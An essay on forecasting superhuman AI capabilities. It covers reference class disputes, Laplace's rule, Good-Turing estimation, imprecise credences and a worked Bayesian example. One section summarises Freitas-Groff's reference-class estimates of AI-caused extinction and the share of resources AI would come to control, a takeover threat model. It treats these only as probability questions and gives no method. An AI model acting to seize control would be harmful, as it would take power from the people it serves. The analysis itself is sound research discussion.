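Learning a method afterwards is also much easier than predicting it. A patient teacher might explain a nuclear bomb to somebody from the 16th century, but the explanation would come too late for a general who had to decide whether to fight a country that had one.

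David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, distinguishes domains where people can understand superhuman performance from domains where they might not. A superhuman chess program still plays chess, so people can follow many of its games and learn from them. Cities may be similar, because a city that its residents couldn't make sense of would be a bad city. He is less sure about biology or the manipulation of people, where a superintelligence might find methods that no human could follow.

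One reply to Manheim is that even chess contains moves nobody can explain. Computers have calculated perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including forced wins that take more than 500 moves. Many moves in these wins have no known explanation except that an exhaustive search found them to be best. If the lack of any other explanation puts a move beyond human understanding, superhuman chess play already includes such moves.

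Manheim answers that these moves come from exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence, and that such searches soon become impossible. There are more than 400 trillion chess positions with up to seven pieces, and each additional piece makes the number many times larger. There are far more possible designs for a virus or a drug. If the best treatments for ageing are like the moves in those endgames, with no pattern that leads to them, a superintelligence might be unable to find them either. If they are more like AlphaGo's 37th move, it could find them without searching everything, whether or not people could understand why they worked.

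## Disputes over which past cases count

Unlike a chess engine, a superintelligence has no record of past results, so forecasters have to use the record of something else. The set of past cases they use is their reference class. Forecasters take an outside view when they predict from the outcomes of those cases, and an inside view when they predict from the causes at work in the new case. People who take an outside view of superhuman minds have reached very different answers because they chose different reference classes.

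### One person in several classes

In 1866 the logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a class, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a story about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only 10 paid. Ten of the thousand were former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

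The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data. That rules out the crowd, but it doesn't settle the choice between the scouts and the Canadians, because neither group includes everyone in the other. The class of Canadian former scouts is narrower than both, but it contains only Alfred.

In this version of the story, we can infer from the totals that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so at least one of them must belong to both groups, and only Alfred does. This follows from all the evidence together, but not from any of the three frequencies alone. If 20 people had paid, the totals would be consistent with Alfred having paid or not.

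Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out a problem with using all the relevant evidence as a general solution: we can't tell which evidence is relevant without already relying on probabilities. To know whether it matters that Alfred is Canadian, for example, we need to know whether Canadians are more likely to pay than other people like him.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that Bayesians face the problem even though they treat probabilities as credences rather than frequencies. A Bayesian needs a prior for Alfred, and if frequencies should guide it, they have to decide which frequency to use. If they allow any prior, they have no reason to prefer 10% to 99%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise says that the real question is which facts about the world should constrain our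 credences.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when we make many predictions. Suppose two models predict which hospital patients will need to come back, and for a group of 1,000 patients, one predicts an average chance of 20% and the other 60%. If 250 of them return, the second model is clearly wrong about the group and the hospital can correct it. Two models that are both consistent with enough data therefore can't disagree widely about a large share of patients. They can still disagree about a single patient, and the arrival of superintelligence is more like a single case.

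### An exchange in 2005

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about this on a mailing list in October 2005. They were discussing when AI would arrive, but the same arguments apply to what it could do. Yudkowsky thought that no past situation was similar enough to permit an outside view. Hanson suggested using predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike anything else, a class that fits any unprecedented event. Someone could collect such predictions, count how many came true and measure how long they took.

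Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what the data would show when he chose this class. He asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a list of the relevant cases, so anyone compiling one would tend to remember the successes or the failures, depending on which they wanted to find.

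He contrasted this with a case where the class was obvious. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making, which they expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

Hanson answered in advance that a biased analyst can bias any method, and that an outside view may still be better than the alternatives. That is true, but his reference class mixes very different predictions. It would include both aeroplanes and perpetual motion machines, so the share that came true would depend on how many of each the analyst listed. Hanson proposed adjusting for other characteristics of the predictions, but the analyst would have to choose those too.

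### Growth modes

In 2008 Hanson proposed a class of past cases with numbers attached. He divided history into growth modes, long periods in which something doubled at a roughly steady rate. Each gave way to a much faster one. The figures below are Hanson's, as Yudkowsky later quoted them, and the last column is derived from them.

| What grew | Start | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
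|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | 57 times |

If the next mode is 60 to 250 times as fast as the present one, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's best-known estimate is shorter, at one to two weeks. *Phase Shifts*, a blog post about his argument, explains that he expects industry to speed up first, until output doubles every six years. The estimate then follows from a further speed-up of 150 to 300 times. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year.

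Hanson expects intelligent machines to cause the change. His 2008 article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, treats the Industrial Revolution and the start of farming as earlier events of the same kind.

Three speed-ups are too few to support such a precise forecast. If we treat them as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the usual formula for predicting a fourth draw gives a 95% range from about a 3-fold to about a 6,000-fold speed-up. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, the economy's doubling time in the next mode could then be anywhere from less than a day to more than five years. The calculation also assumes that brain sizes, populations and economic output belong in one series, and that another speed-up will happen.

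Yudkowsky made the same complaint without the calculation. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), he says nobody should be able to tell him that the next growth mode will double output in "between a month and a year". A forecaster who takes an outside view based on one reference class can seem modest while claiming to know a great deal.

### Rival histories

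Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In them, Hanson considers whether a small team could take over the world by building tools that help it build better tools. He says at most three bursts of mutual improvement among tools have ever changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's example of a failure is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. Engelbart's team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools require a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community.

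Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard to belong on Hanson's list. He would compare self-improving AI with two larger changes, the origin of life and the point when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before. He would conclude that people who expect things to continue much as before will look far too cautious. But he said he would argue from such comparisons only if he had to, and preferred not to.

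Engelbart's failure doesn't tell us much about superhuman minds, because his tools helped people think but weren't smarter than people. Hanson's count of three bursts doesn't give us a success rate, because nobody has counted the sets of tools that could have started a burst and didn't. Another burst would be quite likely if three in ten attempts had succeeded, but very unlikely if only three in a million had.

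### A class with a success rate of zero

In January 2010 a LessWrong user called taw proposed a much less favourable class, "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Such beliefs are common in religion and politics, and taw put their success rate at 0%. On this view, readers should dismiss the idea that superhuman AI will transform the world, and they should do so without studying the arguments for it.

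One reply was that taw's scepticism belongs to the class of beliefs that the future will be like the past, which also has a success rate of zero. Others pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether taw's class requires somebody to have predicted it and, if so, how accurately.

We would also expect a record of failure for anything that hasn't happened yet. In 1902, predictions of powered flight had a success rate of 0%. They would have had the same record if flight had been impossible, so the record was almost no evidence about whether flight was possible (the likelihood ratio was close to 1).

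The failures do show that people often expect a new world for bad reasons. If we knew only that some people believed in superintelligence, taw's class would be a good reason to give their belief little weight. But we can't use it to determine whether computers can switch faster than neurons, or whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.

In an earlier post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), taw had accepted that people can disagree about the proper class. For example, climate scientists' findings seem very credible to someone who classes them as mainstream science, but much less so to someone who classes them as predictions of catastrophe.

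### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky replied to both Hanson and taw in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts that outside views work well for the tasks psychologists have studied. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, and when asked, they said they usually finished one day early.

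He then imagines a forecaster with records of well over a hundred homework assignments. A new student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish 8 days early. The forecaster can confidently predict that she will finish 1 day early. He can ignore her explanation of why this time is different, because the records also show that students who imagine the details become even more optimistic.

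Yudkowsky argues that the outside view, which predicts a new case from past ones, has proved reliable where the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other, and where similar causes are at work each time. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Homework meets these conditions, but he says self-improving AI doesn't, because it differs from farming at least as much as farming differs from industry. He concludes that the outside view's success with homework can't justify treating Hanson's or taw's reference class as conclusive about AI.

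He calls this argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. If a single AI suddenly improved itself, people would say it had resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had resembled farming. If nothing happened, they would compare the prediction to the apocalypse foretold in the Book of Daniel. Each comparison would look obvious only once we knew the result.

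Yudkowsky would instead reason about causes and accept weak, qualitative conclusions. This avoids false precision, but it has no record of success on questions like this one either. A prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly is also hard to refute, because it gives no date or amount.

Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument and had engaged with it for years. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He cares about how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are, where abstractions are the general categories used to decide which things are alike. Outside views tend to use surface features that many people have found useful, while inside views tend to use hidden features and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how well other people had done with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

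We can apply Hanson's test to his own abstraction by predicting each transition using only the speed-ups known before it. Before farming, the only known speed-up was a factor of 148, which would have predicted a farming economy that doubled about every 1,600 years. It actually doubled every 860. Before industry, the two known speed-ups would have predicted a doubling time of about 3 to 6 years, and the actual figure was 15. Predicting no change at that point would have been wrong by a factor of 57, so Hanson's method does much better. But it passed only two tests, Hanson chose where each mode began in hindsight, and both tests assume that a transition was coming.

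The classes in the dispute give very different answers, and one of them gives none.

| Reference class | Past record | What it suggests about superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Events said to resemble nothing else | Nobody has compiled one | Unknown |
| Growth modes | Three speed-ups | Output doubles every few weeks or months |
| Beliefs in a new world | 0%, according to taw | Almost certainly no transformation |
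| The origin of life and of human design | Two enormous changes | A change too large to predict from recent history |
| Teams whose tools improve their tools | Engelbart's team failed | No sudden takeover by one small team |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. Someone who chose growth modes and someone who chose beliefs in a new world could agree on every historical fact in the table and still have credences close to 100% and 0%, respectively.

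### Naming the method

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recommends that people stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he has since heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. He notes that people call one model of AI timelines both an "outside view" and an "inside view". He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he objects that the others benefit from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting.

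He proposes naming the method instead. He reserves "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weak similarities, and that word fits Hanson's growth modes and taw's beliefs better than "reference class". Someone who says "by analogy with farming" prompts readers to ask how similar the two are, and can't cite experiments on Christmas shopping as support.

Some readers thought he went too far. One still finds it useful to distinguish pattern-based reasoning, which is most of what people call an outside view, from reasoning about mechanisms. Another agreed that people should say what they mean but saw no need to ban the term. Clearer language does not settle which reference class to use. If Hanson and taw both said "analogy", they would still disagree about whether AI is more like farming or the apocalypse.

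### Combining several classes

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, recommends combining many outside views and adjusting the result for what is known about the particular case. For example, a visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco can combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own liking for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted her enjoyment. But if she has just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, she should ignore the reviews and wait for the effect to wear off. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

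This is good advice for restaurants because the visitor has eaten in many of them and can learn which sources to trust. For superintelligence, she would have to guess the weights. If one class gives a 5% chance that a superintelligence would transform medicine within ten years and another gives 85%, weighting them one to three gives 65%, and weighting them three to one gives 25%. Either average is less extreme than the estimate from one class alone, but people who disagreed about which class to use would now disagree about how to weight them.

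Past cases that closely resemble the one being forecast tend to be few. *Combining forecasts* gives the example of predicting whether a book will stay in the top three of a bestseller list. Books that were in the top three last week provide the most data but are the least similar to the book in question. Only two books match its position in both of the last two weeks.

Knowing when to adjust is also hard. Muehlhauser's example is the speed at which computer chips perform successive steps, which rose for decades until about 2004, when engineers could no longer reduce the chips' energy use fast enough. In hindsight, reasoning about causes worked better than extending the trend. A researcher who later investigated this for him found that industry reports had warned of such a limit in 2003 to 2005, but found nobody who had predicted that it would stop progress. The reports from 2001 to 2005 still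 projected speeds that turned out to be far too high.

### Freitas-Groff's collection

The most thorough attempt to combine classes is Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He estimates the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of human resources that it would come to control. The table shows his estimates for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What he estimates | Range | Weighted mean |
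|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
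| Newly intelligent species | Share of resources controlled | Near 0–50% | 6.0% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources controlled | 4.7–50% | 20% |
| Major inventions | Chance of transforming society | 1.3–17.8% | 13.7% |
| Automation by AI | Share of the economy | 34.3–69.3% | 30.5% |

Across all the classes, he puts the probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with a mean of about 0.03% to 4%. For the share of resources under AI control, he gives 5% to 60%, with a mean of about 16% to 26%. He calls the work rough, and it contains at least one error. The mean in the last row is below the bottom of its range, which is impossible for a weighted average.

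The means for extinction, 4% and 0.03%, differ by a factor of more than a hundred because he averages the same estimates in two ways. An ordinary average depends mostly on the largest estimates, while a geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, gives the tiny ones much more influence. So people who agreed on every class and every weight could still get either figure, depending on which average they used.

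The reference class problem also arises within each class. About 67% of the genera of very large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are counted as the only newly intelligent genus, the estimate is 67%. Freitas-Groff also considers counting all four genera of great apes. The other three caused no known extinctions, so he divides by four and gets 17%. Counting all 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%.

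He replies to the charge of reference class tennis that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the whole range can be informative. His collection also shows what someone has to believe to reach a particular estimate of the danger. People who expect AI to be very dangerous need to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals, while those who expect almost no danger need to rely on threats such as asteroids. He gives the species class the most weight and treats the results as a starting point for further argument. This improves on choosing a single class, because a critic can change a weight and see how much the answer moves.

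But his figures don't estimate what a superintelligence could accomplish. A low chance of extinction is compatible with enormous ability, because a mind able to cure ageing might never harm anyone or seize anything. Machines could also gain a large share of resources without great ability, because people might hand them control of companies and farms to save money.

Nobody has assembled a similar collection for capability. The obvious place to start is with machines that have already beaten people at particular tasks, though that sample would overrepresent tasks that are easy to score. Roth and Tolbert's result suggests that forecasters could test rival classes by using them to predict many small outcomes instead of one large one. Suppose forecasters list 50 unsolved scientific problems. If one class implies that machines will solve about 40 of them within five years and another implies about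 10, the outcome will count heavily against at least one class. A single question, such as whether a superintelligence would cure ageing, would be a weaker test.

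## Setting probabilities for something without precedent

People who can't agree on a reference class may still need a probability. Statisticians and philosophers have developed several methods, including formulas for events that have never happened, for outcomes nobody has thought of and for arguments that may contain a mistake. Each relies on an assumption that may not hold for superintelligence.

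### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for somebody who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession says that after n successes in N trials,

chance of success on the next trial = (n + 1) / (N + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/5 chance of a fourth sunrise after three sunrises in three days. The rule assumes that every possible success rate was equally probable at the start, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observations.

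The rule also applies to events that have never happened. After N trials with no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2), which is small but never zero.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried this on artificial general intelligence, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. He counted each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as a failed trial. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance within 16 years.

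Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If each month is a trial, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

His generalisation replaces Laplace's starting point with a first-trial probability, p, that the forecaster chooses. After n failures,

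chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n).

Laplace's rule is the special case where p is 1/2. Davidson's central estimate is 1/300 a year, which is like starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After 70 real failures, the total is one success in 370 trials, so the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within the next 20 years |
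|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 10.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 1.8% |

Seventy years of failure lower a first-trial probability of 1/300 by only about a fifth, because someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from its first few decades. The result therefore depends mainly on the first-trial probability, which has to be estimated from something other than the record of failure.

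Davidson bases p on reference classes. For example, if scientists had solved a quarter of hard computing problems within 20 years of starting, p would be 1/61. One class he actually uses is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, for which he lists 11 examples that took a median of 75 years. He calls all his arguments for p fairly weak, and he thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Disagreements about which past cases count therefore lead to disagreements about p.

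The formula also ignores everything about the failures except their number. It gives 1/370 whether the machines built so far can barely play checkers or can prove open conjectures. Davidson lists this as a weakness, but he intended the result as a prior that forecasters would update on such evidence.

### When the next attempt is different

Both formulas assume that past and future trials are alike in kind. More precisely, they assume that trials are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the results doesn't change the probability of the sequence. Under Laplace's rule, a success followed by two failures has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/12. Two failures followed by a success have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of trials as exchangeable has to reason as if they all had the same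 unknown chance of success.

This fits a series of attempts by similar people with similar tools. *Learning and Projectibility* argues that a stable environment, such as the dinosaurs had for many millions of years, helps prediction much more than scientific method does. Human problem-solving has had some of this stability, because human brains have hardly changed over the period on record.

A superintelligence's attempt at a problem isn't exchangeable with earlier human attempts. If people tried to cure ageing for 70 years and failed, and a superintelligence then tried for a year, we couldn't treat its year as the 71st trial in the same series.

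The human failures are still evidence, but mainly about whether a cure is possible. Suppose the chance that a cure is possible was initially 50%, and that people had a 20% chance of finding a possible cure in 70 years. Their failure lowers the chance that a cure is possible to 44%. A mind certain to find any possible cure within a year would then have a 44% chance of success, compared with 0.27% from Davidson's formula. If people had instead had a 90% chance of finding a possible cure, their failure would lower the mind's chance of success to 9%.

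Davidson also tries counting researchers' years of work or increases in computing power as trials, instead of calendar years. Both have grown quickly, so more trials fit into each future year. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers' years and 15% with computing power. These versions still assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success.

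### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Laplace's rule needs a list of possible outcomes, even if the list is only "success" and "failure". In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) considers what to do when the list is incomplete. An explorer in a new region may expect to see black crows and then come across a giant panda. Even if she had never imagined a panda, and so couldn't have given a probability for seeing one, she could have given a probability for meeting some new species.

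Alan Turing and his statistical assistant I. J. Good worked on this problem while breaking codes during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations.

Suppose a moth trap has caught 500 moths, including 40 species that appear only once. The chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is about 40/500, or 8%, because a moth picked at random from the 500 has that chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 499.

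The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had proposed a different rule in 1838. Zabell explains it with an urn that contains one black ball. Whenever somebody draws the black ball, they put it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. Whenever they draw a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. After N draws the urn holds N + 1 balls, so the chance of a new colour is 1/(N + 1). If the black ball counts as θ ordinary balls, the chance is

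θ / (N + θ).

De Morgan gave little justification for his rule, but Zabell derives it using work by the mathematician John Kingman. We can't assign a prior to each species before we know which species exist, but we can assign one to patterns, such as the share of moths that belong to the most common species, whichever that turns out to be. If we assume the order of the observations doesn't matter and choose a natural prior over these patterns, De Morgan's rule follows.

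But with θ fixed, the rule uses only the number of observations. If θ is 1, the chance of a new species after 500 moths is 1/501, whether they all belonged to one species or to 500 different ones. The Good–Turing estimate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. Both estimates are too extreme, but they depend on the variety in the sample, and Zabell credits Turing with noticing how informative that variety can be. De Morgan's rule can also take variety into account if a statistician estimates θ from the data.

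Suppose a historian sorts 200 medical breakthroughs by how they work, and 30 of them work in a way that no other does. The Good–Turing estimate gives a 15% chance that the next breakthrough will work in a new way. The historian could raise this figure by dividing antibiotics into ten narrower kinds, some of which would appear only once. The estimate assumes that the next breakthrough comes from the same process as the earlier ones, but a superintelligence might search where people never looked, and most of its breakthroughs might then work in new ways.

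Even with a good estimate, we wouldn't know what the new treatment could do. It might cure ageing or just be a slightly better cough syrup. Smithson (2019) says in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces* that there are very few guidelines for forming beliefs when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

Some people put the chance of a superhuman feat close to 0% or 100% because they have an argument that seems to settle the matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The full probability is

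P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A),

where X is the event and A means that the argument is sound.

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

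A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A paper can also contain a serious mistake and never be retracted.

They separate three places where an argument can go wrong:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because he didn't know that radioactive decay produces heat.
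- **Model.** The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth through one particular process was less than two in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument, though the corrected estimate was still tiny. The physicists had counted the Earth's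 survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative.

A more extreme probability doesn't solve the problem. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If possible flaws in the argument left even a 10^−12 chance of disaster, it would make no practical difference whether the calculated figure was 10^−40 or 10^−20.

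The same reasoning applies to claims about superintelligence. Suppose a physicist argues that there is only a one-in-a-million chance that any mind could forecast the weather 60 days ahead. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance that such forecasts are possible if it is flawed, the total probability is about 1%. The correction also lowers very high probabilities. Suppose someone argues that there is a 99.99% chance that a superintelligence could do something. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 40% chance that the feat is possible if it is flawed, the total is about 94%.

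The hardest number to choose is P(X|not-A), the probability we would give X if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues admit that people often have very little idea what it should be. When X has no precedent, choosing this number is close to the original problem of estimating how probable X is.

A second argument helps if it could be right when the first is wrong. Suppose two arguments against 60-day forecasts each have an independent 5% chance of being flawed. Both are then flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of such forecasts falls from 1% to about 0.05%. But if both rely on the same theory of the atmosphere, they may fail together, so the second adds much less.

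### A range instead of a number

People give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads because they know how coins behave, but someone who gives a 50% chance that a superintelligence could cure ageing may have no idea. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a single number is unjustified when the evidence is this thin, because it implies information that the person doesn't have. He would represent their opinion by a set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. For example, the person might say "between 10% and 90%" without picking a figure in that range.

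The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a different precise opinion. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule. If the members' credences range from 10% to 90% and the likelihood ratio is 4, the new range is about 31% to 97%.

An example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why a range may describe some people's opinions better than a single probability. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more probable. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The choices make more sense if the chance of red is exactly 1/3, the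 chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and people prefer bets with known odds.

The philosopher Roger White objects that imprecise credences can respond to evidence in an absurd way. Suppose your credence that ageing is curable ranges from 10% to 90%, and somebody tosses a fair coin out of your sight. A person who knows both the result and whether ageing is curable says whether the two "match", where heads matches "curable" and tails matches "incurable".

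If they match, the coin landed heads if and only if ageing is curable, so your credence in heads spreads from 50% to the whole range from 10% to 90%. The same happens if they don't match. You know in advance that either answer will make you less certain about a fair coin, an effect philosophers call dilation.

A precise credence doesn't behave like this. Someone who is 30% confident that ageing is curable will give heads 30% after hearing "match" and 70% after hearing "no match". The two answers are equally likely, so the average stays at 50%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. This is true for every member of the committee, but the range of their credences still widens.

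One defence is that your new uncertainty about the coin is appropriate, because the answer ties the coin to a question you know almost nothing about. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore two other responses, which are to change the rule for updating and to disallow the sets of probabilities that dilate.

A very wide range also makes learning difficult. If the committee includes every credence between 0% and 100%, some members will still be arbitrarily close to 0% and others to 100% after any finite amount of ordinary evidence. To learn from the evidence, you have to exclude some opinions at the start, which again requires judgement.

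Ranges can also leave a decision unresolved. Suppose a foundation can spend £40 million on factories that will be worth £100 million if a cure for ageing arrives and nothing otherwise. At a credence of 10% it should expect to lose £30 million, and at 90% it should expect to gain £50 million. Requiring every committee member to approve the spending lets the most pessimistic member decide, while averaging their opinions replaces the range with a single number.

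*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the risks of AI, argues that we have to use rough and contested probabilities whenever we can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. A range of probabilities is still useful if the foundation can see which assumptions produce each end.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of the new drugs chosen by the best human teams pass all their trials. Choosing drugs of which at least 40% pass would then be a superhuman feat, and the question is whether a superintelligence could do it. All these numbers are invented.

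The observer considers three hypotheses about headroom, defined by the highest pass rate any mind could achieve with the available information. The last column gives the chance that an existing program, well short of superintelligence, would do twice as well as the best human teams in a small test.

| Headroom | Highest possible pass rate | Prior | Chance that a superintelligence achieves the feat | Chance that the program does well |
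|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Below 15% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Moderate | 15% to 45% | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| Large | Above 45% | 15% | 70% | 60% |

The feat is impossible if there is almost no headroom, and the program could then do well only by luck. Even if there is a lot of headroom, a superintelligence might still fall short of what is possible.

Before seeing any evidence, the observer's credence in the feat is the average of the three chances, weighted by the priors:

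0.50 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 14%.

Then a company reports that its program did twice as well as the best human teams. The observer multiplies each prior by the chance of this result under that hypothesis, which gives 0.05 for almost no headroom, 0.105 for moderate headroom and 0.09 for large headroom. Dividing each by their total of 0.245 gives posteriors of 20%, 43% and 37%. The observer's credence in the feat rises from 14% to 30%.

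A second company now reports the same success with its own program. If the two results were independent, the observer could multiply by the same chances again. Credence in large headroom would rise to 60%, and credence in the feat to 45%.

But suppose the second program learned from the same database and chose mostly the same drugs. The observer thinks there is an 80% chance that its result simply repeats the first one, and a 20% chance that it is a fresh test. Given the first success, the chance of a second is then

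0.8 + 0.2 × (chance of success in a fresh test).

This comes to 82% with almost no headroom, 86% with moderate headroom and 92% with large headroom. The likelihood ratio between large headroom and almost none is only about 1.12, compared with 6 for a fresh test. The credence in the feat should therefore rise only from 30% to 31%. Treating the results as independent and raising it to 45% would count much of the same evidence twice.

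The error grows with the number of reports. If ten companies announced successes and the observer treated them as independent, his credence would exceed 99% in large headroom and reach 70% in the feat. If the last nine had only repeated the first result, his credence in the feat should still be 30%. Real evidence about superintelligence may overlap similarly, for example when several AI systems learn from the same text and take the same tests.

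The priors matter even more in this example. The next table adds a sceptic, who assigns a prior of 90% to almost no headroom, 8% to moderate headroom and 2% to large headroom, and an optimist, who assigns 10%, 40% and 50%. Both agree with the first observer about everything else.

| Credence in the feat | Sceptic | First observer | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 2% | 14% | 39% |
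| After the first result | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| After both, allowing for the overlap | 9% | 31% | 53% |
| After both, wrongly treated as independent | 25% | 45% | 60% |

After both results, the three people's estimates still range from 9% to 53%, although they agree on how probable each result was under every hypothesis. Someone who can't choose between their priors could report this range as an imprecise credence. Double counting distorts the sceptic's estimate the most, nearly tripling it.

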